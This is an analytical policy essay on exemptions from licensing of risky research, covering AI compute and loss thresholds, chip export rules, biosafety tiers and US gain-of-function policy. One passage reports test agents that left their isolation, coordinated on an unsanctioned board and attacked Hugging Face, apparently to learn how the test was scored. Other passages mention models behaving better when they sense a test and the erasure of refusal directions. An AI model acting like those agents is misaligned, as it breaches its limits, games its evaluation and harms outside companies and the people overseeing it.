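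The section is inconsistent. It directs the official to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official cannot lower it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 36 between two reviews. If the official then found that models trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the Act. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its threshold in either direction.

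Heim and Koessler mention two sensible reasons to raise a threshold: experience may show that some models are safer than people feared, and society may get better at withstanding attacks. A third is that smaller organisations will reach any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. A power only to raise the threshold also reassures investors in a small company that no official can suddenly bring the company under the rules. Such a power makes sense for revenue and spending thresholds, where inflation alone would draw in more companies over time, but much less sense for compute.

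Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He estimates that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that amount, which weakens Sacks's comparison, at least for Anthropic. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

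Sacks has a stronger argument about the future. A well-run Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. By 2028, many companies with no dangerous model could be above the threshold. This is a strong argument against requiring a licence at 10²⁵ operations, but a weaker one against requiring a short notification.

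### Measuring what the model has learned

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to measure the result of pretraining, the first training phase, instead of its size. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

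In a post, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Its GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70. The post proposes "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be an industry commitment, not enforced by a licence or regulator.

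Loss has an advantage over compute as a basis for exemptions. When someone finds a way to reach the same loss with a sixth of the operations, a compute threshold becomes too lax, but a loss limit remains as strict as before. This matters in practice because OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

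Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The most damaging is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
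| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can't reflect gains from post-training because developers measure it before post-training begins, whereas a compute threshold could at least include post-training compute in the total.

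Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the figure while giving up almost nothing. They could change the last part of the training schedule, for example, so that the loss looked worse but the finished model worked just as well. This wouldn't hurt sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A company that wanted a poor score on capability tests, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains one. They expect competent auditors to catch crude tricks, but subtler ones would be harder to catch because developers can have good reasons to change how they train.

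*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raises the further problem of comparing companies. Anthropic's models split text into more and shorter tokens than OpenAI's, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble the texts fairly easily.

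Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A flawed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. Anthropic compared four recent Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. This is weak evidence for Kaplan's objection, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also didn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning separately, so it can't show that a smaller model with more of it would be worse.

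Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit as part of a wider scheme, because it would gain some time. They worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and that those algorithms could leak or cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit was lifted.

Loss has a more basic defect as the basis for a research exemption: nobody can measure it until training is under way. Developers can forecast it from smaller runs, but an official would have to trust the forecast. A small laboratory may never have done the smaller runs, but it can still gauge the size of a planned run by multiplying the number of parameters (N) by the number of training tokens (D).

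### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, come closest to measuring the danger itself. Their results reflect every source of ability, including distillation and post-training. Heim and Koessler still reject them as a first filter, because a developer can't test a model before training it.

Tests are also getting harder to design. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Pachocki expects future models to recognise more often that they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

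A developer below the compute threshold could still start training without permission, but would have to test the finished model if it was near the threshold, and would lose the exemption if the model performed too well on the tests. This would identify an unexpectedly capable small model before its release. It would not prevent theft of the model during training, which was one of the reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for considering a development licence.

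### Spending and total compute

A limit on the cost of a single run has few advantages. Cost rises with compute, but the same money buys more operations each year as chips improve, so a fixed dollar limit loosens even faster than a fixed compute limit. Inflation tightens the dollar limit, but much too slowly to make up the difference.

A company's total spending on AI is more informative than the compute used in a single training run. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, but only after paying for the experiments that made this possible. A threshold based on total research spending would cover such a company however efficient its final runs were, and would exempt nearly all university groups. But it would miss a small team that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. The FRONTIER Act applies its spending thresholds only to developers who have already trained a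 model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the total compute that a company spends on making AI more capable, with room for safety research and some other work. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Their proposal would work like an aggregation rule, because a company couldn't avoid the limit by dividing its research into many small runs. But somebody would have to decide which work makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress. That makes sense for a giant company, but it could be hard on a small laboratory if a legislature applied the same definition to everyone.

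### The small-order exception for chips

The United States once had an exemption based on chips, which are easier to count than operations. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to most countries and capped the number each of those countries could receive. Under an exception for small orders, a recipient could get the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips didn't count towards its country's cap. The White House said the great majority of orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

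The exception was generous enough that one year's exempt order of 1,700 H100s could train a model above the EU threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 170 days. Reaching 10²⁶ would take them more than four and a half years. The limit was therefore consistent with the rule's other threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, above which the rule restricted exports of some models' weights. Efficiency gains would have weakened both limits.

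Because the limit applied to a whole year's deliveries, a buyer couldn't avoid it by splitting a large order into small ones. But the buyer could keep the chips and order another 1,700 the next year. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, so the exception was never properly tested.

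## Sorting biological research by hazard

Regulators who set limits in grams, becquerels or training compute assume that a small amount can do little harm. They can't assume this for bacteria and viruses, which multiply. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can have a billion descendants after 30 divisions, or ten hours. Starting a culture with one cell instead of a thousand delays its growth by only ten divisions, or a little over three hours. Biosafety regulators therefore sort experiments mainly by what an organism can do and how researchers plan to change it.

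### The American tiers

The main American rules for work with genetically modified organisms are the Guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's academic biomedical research. The Guidelines cover DNA and RNA that scientists have joined together or synthesised, and any cells, organisms or viruses that contain them. An approval under the Guidelines works much like a licence, but because compliance is a condition of funding, the penalty for ignoring them is the loss of grants. A company with no NIH money can choose whether to follow them.

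Each institution sets up a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside. The committee starts from the organism's Risk Group. Organisms in Risk Group 1 don't cause disease in healthy adults. Those in Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Organisms in Groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, which doctors may be able to prevent or treat for Group 3 but usually can't for Group 4.

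| Section | Who must agree | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and the committee | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
| III-B | NIH's science policy office and the committee | Mainly genes for toxins that kill half the animals tested at under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight |
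| III-C | The committee and any other responsible regulators | Transferring genes into people |
| III-D | The committee | Modified organisms in Risk Groups 2 to 4, much work with animals, cultures above 10 litres |
| III-E | Nobody in advance; the researcher notifies the committee on starting | Anything that no other section covers |
| III-F | Nobody | Exempt experiments |

The order in which a researcher checks these sections matters. III-A, III-B and III-C override everything else, so an experiment that matches one of them can't be exempt. III-F comes next and overrides III-D and III-E. An experiment that matches none of the sections falls under III-E, where the researcher can start at once but the committee will still review the work. Experiments that the drafters didn't foresee therefore usually get a light check, which is a reasonable compromise between not reviewing them at all and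 delaying them all.

Amount still plays a small part. A culture of more than 10 litres needs the committee's approval because a large spill is harder to contain. The Guidelines also treat a virus as defective if no more than two-thirds of its genome is present, so cell cultures containing it generally need only notification.

### What makes an experiment exempt

Section III-F lists eight kinds of exempt material, most of which are exempt for one of two reasons. The first is that the material can't spread. The Guidelines exempt synthetic DNA that cannot copy itself in any living cell, provided it isn't designed to change a genome permanently and doesn't produce a very potent toxin. They also exempt DNA outside any organism if nobody has altered it to get through cell membranes.

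Other material is exempt because nature already produces it, or something very close to it. Researchers may copy a sequence exactly from a single natural source, move a bacterium's own DNA around within its species, or combine DNA from species that already exchange it. These experiments add little to the risks people already face. The natural source must exist today, so the exemption doesn't cover extinct viruses such as the 1918 influenza.

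Many lethal viruses are natural, though, so being natural is a poor guide to safety. The exemption is tolerable because other rules still apply. The Select Agent Program, for instance, requires registration for listed viruses whether or not anyone has modified them.

The eighth category lets the NIH director exempt, after public comment, any class of experiments that presents no significant risk to health or the environment. The agency can therefore add exemptions as it gains experience, without rewriting the rest of the Guidelines.

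### One harmless experiment in three systems

Suppose a student puts the gene for a fluorescent jellyfish protein into *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium, and grows half a litre of it. Teaching laboratories do this routinely.

In the United States the experiment is exempt under the eighth category, because an appendix to the Guidelines covers most work with K-12. The student may still have to fill in a form. North Dakota State University's *NIH Guidelines Resource* requires researchers to register exempt studies with the university's committee. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure of their category to register. Both policies protect the universities' funding, but registering uses some of the time the exemption was meant to save.

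Australia regulates the same work by statute, whoever pays for it. Its Gene Technology Regulations 2001 call work with a modified organism a "dealing". The student's experiment is an exempt dealing because the regulations list K-12 as a safe host, the added gene is harmless, no vessel holds more than 25 litres and nobody intends to release the bacteria. The next tier up covers notifiable low-risk dealings. A biosafety committee must confirm beforehand that the work belongs in this tier, and the institution reports it to the national Gene Technology Regulator once a year. Riskier dealings need a licence from the Regulator.

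The EU's Directive 2009/41/EC sorts contained work with modified micro-organisms into four classes, from negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4). The user assesses the risk and picks the class. If the user is unsure which of two classes applies, the stricter precautions normally apply. The jellyfish experiment is in class 1. The laboratory must notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for such work, but later class 1 experiments need only a written risk assessment kept on file at the laboratory.

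The table shows what happens if the student puts the same harmless gene into more dangerous organisms.

| Host | NIH Guidelines | Australia | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* K-12 | Exempt | Exempt dealing | Class 1: one notification for the premises, then records |
| *Salmonella* (Risk Group 2) | Committee approval | Notifiable low-risk dealing | Class 2: notification of the work |
| Ebola virus (Risk Group 4) | Committee approval and the highest containment; the Select Agent Program also requires registration | Licence | Class 4: written consent, which is a licence |

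The three systems rank the experiments in the same order and differ most in how they treat the least hazardous ones. The European rule requires a laboratory to notify the authorities once, so they know where people modify microbes. American and Australian officials have no such record for exempt work. A single notification seems worthwhile if the form is short, because it tells inspectors where to start looking when they learn that a class of work thought to be harmless is dangerous.

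Changing the inserted gene can affect the hazard as much as changing the host. If the student replaced the jellyfish gene with the one for botulinum toxin, the same half-litre of bacteria would need approval from NIH itself. So a list of safe hosts also needs conditions on which genes people put into them.

### NIH's plan to drop the exempt tier

The current Guidelines cover an experiment only if it involves genetic modification. They therefore cover *E. coli* K-12 with a jellyfish gene, though they then exempt it, but don't cover an unmodified pathogen. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy based on hazard. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would apply to laboratory work that involves a known or potential risk to human health, including work with natural pathogens and toxins. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that modified plants would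 no longer be covered.

NIH describes the draft as a way of "removing red tape for low-risk research", and for some work it would be. A single committee member could approve several kinds of experiment that now go to the full committee, such as work with certain disabled viral vectors. But the draft has no equivalent of Section III-F, so work with modified Risk Group 1 organisms would need approval from one committee member before it starts. The jellyfish experiment, which now needs no federal paperwork, would probably need an approval that the committee then records in its public minutes.

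NIH's draft policy covers only research with a known or potential risk to health, and it defines a biological agent as one that causes human disease. Few Risk Group 1 organisms fit that definition, so a researcher could argue that the policy doesn't cover harmless work with E. coli K-12. The draft would be clearer if it kept a short list of exempt experiments. ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, surveyed its field in 2025 and 2026 on possible changes to NIH's policy, including ways to streamline oversight of well-understood, low-risk research. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH hasn't issued a final version.

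### Lists of organisms and definitions by outcome

Risk Groups and the select agent list both classify organisms by name. A researcher can look up *Salmonella* in a minute and get the same answer as a colleague in another state. But a list includes only organisms that are already known. In January 2020 no list named the virus that causes COVID-19. A list can also miss a dangerous virus's unlisted relative after somebody has made that relative more dangerous. NIH's draft warns that an organism doesn't belong in Group 1 just because it is absent from the higher Risk Groups.

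The alternative to listing organisms is to define dangerous research by its likely result, such as a virus that spreads more easily. This covers unlisted and even undiscovered organisms, but someone has to predict the result of an experiment that is often run to find out what will happen.

The first US policy on dual-use research in biology, from 2012, applied only to experiments that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and were likely to have one of seven effects. Most biologists could stop after checking the list. When the government considered removing the list in 2023, COGR, an association of research universities, objected that scientists and committees would have to assess "an unlimited number of pathogens and toxins". COGR also expected institutions to reach different answers about the same organism.

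Both objections are sound. A regulator can meet the first by exempting a published list of harmless organisms and applying the outcome test to everything else, as Australia does with its safe hosts. The second, disagreement between institutions, is harder to resolve because it comes from differing predictions. Publishing past decisions would help, just as court judgments help lawyers predict the next case.

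### US policy on making pathogens more dangerous

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The jellyfish experiment is technically an example, and most such research is harmless. The policy debate is about the small part that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Since 2014 the government has several times changed how it defines and handles that part.

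| Policy | What it covered | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | No new federal funding |
| 2017 framework | Work expected to create an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen | Review by the health department before funding |
| 2024 policy | Category 1: a wider list of agents, combined with one of nine outcomes. Category 2: enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Review by the institution and funder for category 1, and by the department as well for category 2 |
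| May 2025 executive order | Work on any agent or toxin that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Suspension or termination of federal funding |
| July 2026 policy | The same outcomes, plus work with a "substantial risk" of achieving them | A ban on federal funding, with review of borderline projects |

The early policies exempted public health work. The 2014 pause generally exempted the testing of naturally occurring viruses, and the 2017 framework excluded surveillance and vaccine production. These exemptions kept flu vaccines on schedule. The 2017 framework also had a review panel, which saw only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The low number could mean that few projects were dangerous or that funders sent too few to the panel. Reason takes the second view and cites coronavirus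 experiments in Wuhan, which NIH helped to fund and the panel never vetted. NIH said those experiments didn't meet the definition of research that needed review. The panel couldn't settle the question because it saw only what the funder had already classified as dangerous.

The 2024 policy merged the earlier ones and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It would have covered some previously exempt work with small amounts of toxin, as COGR warned its members. President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May, and NIH dropped the 2024 policy two days later in its *Implementation Update*. In June, NIH issued a further notice ruling out any exceptions to the suspensions. The order had called for a replacement within 120 days, but the White House took more than 14 months.

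### The policy in force in late 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates from 20 July. It drops the list of agents and uses two tests. The work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

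1. making an agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a population more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Research that meets both tests can't receive federal money. Research that might meet them is called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency can fund it only after an independent federal board has reviewed it. Other domestic research needs no board review, though the scientist leading a project must state in writing that it doesn't meet either definition. If the statement is false, the scientist or the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

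The policy has no exemption for small amounts. Its definition of a biological agent includes toxins in any quantity, so a laboratory with 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, an amount it can hold without a federal certificate, would still lose funding for a project that made the toxin dangerous in one of the seven ways. Medical work has no clear exemption either. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products, but reviewers still weigh each project's benefits against the harm. Agencies can request a faster review, within 30 days, in a declared health emergency or where national security depends on the work.

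The ban does not cover two kinds of work. Scientists may design new organisms on a computer unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Otherwise, the policy applies only once they propose to make one. This sets the limit at the point where something could escape from the laboratory, though a published design could help somebody else make the organism. The ban also doesn't apply to private funding, and the policy acknowledges that ending the banned research everywhere would take legislation. But an institution that receives federal life-science funds must screen all its life-science research and report privately funded cases once a year.

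The hardest boundaries are those between banned, reviewable and free research. A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome means a ban. Research has the "potential" for such an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figures for these terms and does not add up small risks. If each of 1,000 experiments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous virus, experts might reasonably call that outcome highly unlikely for every one. Yet the chance that at least one experiment would produce such a virus is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Judging experiments one at a time by their likely outcomes has the same weakness as exempting small amounts without an aggregation rule.

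SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Others object to the ban itself. Experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) argue that it could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. The disagreement is largely about whether researchers could learn the same things from safer experiments. If they could, the ban does little harm, but otherwise the harm depends on how much the knowledge would help in a real outbreak, which is very hard to estimate in advance.

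The middle tier isn't currently working. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged projects on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November to publish guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to wait for it. So projects that may turn out to be acceptable have been suspended along with the banned ones, some since mid-2025.

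### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person.

American rules already treated highly pathogenic bird flu as a select agent, but they mainly governed who could hold the virus and how securely they had to keep it. No government-wide policy required funders to ask beforehand whether an experiment might help the virus spread. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, considered the question only after the teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

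In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause the following month. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because countries watching for dangerous mutations needed the results. In March the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full within months.

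The board's change of mind shows how little a late classification can achieve. The viruses already existed, so only the text could still be controlled. The government issued its 2012 dual-use policy in the same month as the second vote, and moved the assessment to an earlier stage. The case would be easy to classify under the 2026 policy, because the experiments aimed to find out whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals, a listed outcome, and the possible harm was a pandemic.

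### The Boston University coronavirus study

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid virus that combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the rest of an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. In mice that are unusually vulnerable to the virus, the early strain killed all of them, the hybrid 80 per cent and Omicron none.

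The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work in advance, but nobody had sent it for federal review. After press reports about the hybrid, an official at the NIH institute for infectious diseases said the team should have discussed its plans with the institute first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIH grants had supported only tools and methods used in them. It also denied that the work was gain-of-function research, since the hybrid was less lethal than the early strain.

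Whether the hybrid was "enhanced" depends on which parent it is compared with, since it was less deadly than one and much deadlier than the other. The mouse results don't establish how deadly it would be in humans, because the early strain killed every mouse but only about 1 in 100 infected people. The 2017 framework based the need for review on what scientists could reasonably anticipate before the experiment, so the 80 per cent figure wasn't directly relevant to whether the team should have asked for one.

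The 2026 policy would have settled only part of this dispute. It requires the university to screen the project regardless of who funded it, but if the funding was private, the university would only have to report the project in an annual return. Its definition still doesn't name a baseline for "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent. NIH's draft biosafety policy comes closer to naming one. It has committees consider the highest Risk Group among all the sources of an organism's genes, which suggests comparing a hybrid with its most dangerous parent.

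By that standard the Boston hybrid was not an enhancement, at least in mice. But the main reason for concern was its combination of severity and immune evasion. By late 2022 most people had some immunity to the early strain, and Omicron's spike was good at evading it. A virus with that spike and most of the early strain's severity could be worse for the public than either parent, even though it was no more severe than the early strain and no better at evading immunity than Omicron. Under the draft, committees should also assess such combined effects, which requires a prediction about people as well as a result in mice.

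## Sorting AI research by subject and method

A biosafety committee can look up an organism's Risk Group before an experiment starts, but AI research has no equivalent list. A regulator could try to write one by subject, exempting research that explains or tests models and requiring a license for research that makes them more capable. This list would separate projects that a compute threshold treats alike, but it would be harder to apply because researchers use the same models, code and chips for every subject and can switch subjects in an afternoon.

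### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a trained model's weights produce its answers. They usually work on an existing model and need little compute, so they rarely create a new model that somebody could steal or misuse. Their work may also help people discover whether a model is deceiving them.

The results of interpretability research can still weaken a model's safeguards. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that in each of 13 open chat models, one pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused a harmful request. When the researchers erased the pattern, the models complied. The finding showed safety researchers how shallow the refusals were, but it also gave others a way to remove them using little compute. Interpretability can also help people build better models. In 2022, Fu and colleagues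 published a faster alternative to the standard language-model design, which they tested on a pattern-copying task taken from interpretability research.

Neither case is a good argument for requiring a licence. Anyone who had the weights of those chat models could already train the refusals away, so requiring a licence for the research would have reduced the risk only a little. Of the subjects discussed here, interpretability has the best claim to an exemption.

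### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Some researchers test whether a model can do harmful things, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. They do this to prevent harm, often without training a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban large training runs, and puts safety evaluations first among the activities that could get special permission.

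Testers who want to find the limit of what a model can do often turn off its refusals, give it tools and let it try many times. They deliberately create conditions that a developer tries to prevent in ordinary use.

OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

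The incident shows that safety work is not inherently low-risk. The test had a protective purpose, but the agents still harmed an outside company. An exemption for all safety research, or for all work that trains no model, would have covered this test.

The test was dangerous because it combined capable models, many copies and poor isolation. A student who runs the same test on a small model on a laptop creates almost no risk. The incident is therefore a better argument for attaching conditions to the exemption, such as proper isolation and a limit on the number of agents, than for licensing every test. If developers needed a licence to test a model but not to use it, some would test less.

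### Small experiments on training methods

Researchers first use small models to test new training methods, such as changes to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the mix of training text or the design of the network. An experiment of 10²⁰ operations takes one H100 chip about 70 hours and costs about $175. The run uses a hundred-thousandth of the computation at the EU threshold, and the model it produces is too weak to hurt anyone.

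The central difficulty in exempting AI research by risk is that an experiment can be harmless in itself and still make every later model cheaper or stronger. Suppose an experiment reveals a way to get the same result with 10 per cent less compute, and the saving also holds for large models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million, so a developer who adopts the method saves about $17 million or gets a stronger model for the same money. Every later developer can do the same, even after the model used in the experiment has been forgotten.

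A large discovery could undo a set of rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. After another discovery of that size, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ with the old methods, which is more than the 4 × 10²⁴ or so used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Developers could then legally train the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent.

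Officials would struggle to pick out the experiments that matter. Davidson pointed out that many techniques help more at large scale, so a reviewer who saw only small-scale results could mistake an important technique for a minor one. Other techniques look impressive in small models but fail in large ones. The most reliable way to tell them apart is to test them in a large run, which might need a licence anyway.

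The cost-benefit rule can include this indirect harm. Let q be the chance that an experiment produces a method that developers widely adopt, and s the amount by which that method raises the chance of a disaster. The experiment's contribution to p is q × s. Suppose q is one in 10,000 and s is one in 1,000. If a disaster costs $10 billion and a licence removes half the risk, licensing the experiment prevents $500 of expected harm, a hundredth of the licence's $50,000 cost. If a disaster costs $10 trillion, the licence prevents $500,000 of expected harm and is worth its cost.

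People who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about the exemption because they have different disasters in mind. Someone who worries about large industrial accidents should exempt the experiment, while someone who worries about human extinction might not. But even the latter should doubt that a licence removes half the risk. If another laboratory would find the same method a few months later, the licence only delays the discovery, and a national licence doesn't bind researchers abroad. Restricting small experiments makes most sense if nearly every country does it, which helps explain why the strictest proposal is a treaty.

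### Biological models trained on sensitive data

Biological models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation affects a protein or to design new molecules for medicines. Such a model can't write a fraudulent email or attack a computer, and most are small compared with language models. Even Evo 2, a large one that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.2 × 10²⁴ training operations, about a fifth of the EU threshold.

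The danger of biological models depends more on their training data than on compute. A small model trained on measurements of which mutations help a virus spread could help someone design a more dangerous one. President Biden's executive order accounted for this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. That would have covered Evo 2, but a small model trained on the most sensitive data could still have fallen below it.

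Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. This lowers the risk only as long as nobody trains the model further on those genomes, and anyone who has them can do so because the weights are public.

The best way to sort AI research by subject is probably by its training data. A developer knows what is in the training set before training starts, and better algorithms don't change which data is sensitive. A regulator could generally exempt biological models but require a review, whatever the model's size, if the data includes measurements of how mutations make dangerous viruses more contagious or help them evade immunity. This would resemble Australia's approach to modified organisms, which combines a list of safe hosts with conditions on the added genes. It would also fill a gap in the 2026 US policy on pathogens, which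 mostly doesn't restrict designing an organism on a computer until scientists propose to make it.

### AI systems that do AI research

Alignment research tries to make AI models behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents doing this research at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

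This is among the safest AI research by subject and size, but it changes how much work an exemption would cover. A legislator who exempts small experiments may picture a student who runs a few each month. A company that spent $1.75 million on chips could have agents run 10,000 experiments of 10²⁰ operations each. If one experiment in 10,000 produces a widely adopted method, the company could expect to find one such method. All the experiments would be exempt unless the law had an aggregation rule that counted them together.

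The agents worked on failures they could measure, so they could tell whether an idea had helped. Training efficiency is also easy to measure, and similar agents could probably search for more efficient methods. The greatest worry is a feedback loop in which each generation of models speeds up research on the next.

A ban on using AI for AI research would be far too broad, because almost every developer already uses AI to write code. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who describes a spectrum that runs from mundane tasks, such as writing data-filtering code, to models building their successors without human involvement. Amodei suggests drawing the line with a waiting period, so that a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days.

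This rule classifies research by the tool that does it. People could still do research themselves or with older models, so it would hinder a university group very little. It also wouldn't achieve much by itself. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects to gain about two weeks if the company keeps it up. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and also favours limits on the compute that companies use for AI research.

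### What four proposals would leave free

Governments have not adopted any of these proposals. The table shows what each would let researchers do without asking for permission.

| Proposal | What it leaves free | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues, emergency plan | Work on consumer computers, if this stays safe | A ban on research that makes AI algorithms more efficient |
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Training runs below 10²² operations, and research on specific applications | Restrictions on research into better general training methods, whatever its size |
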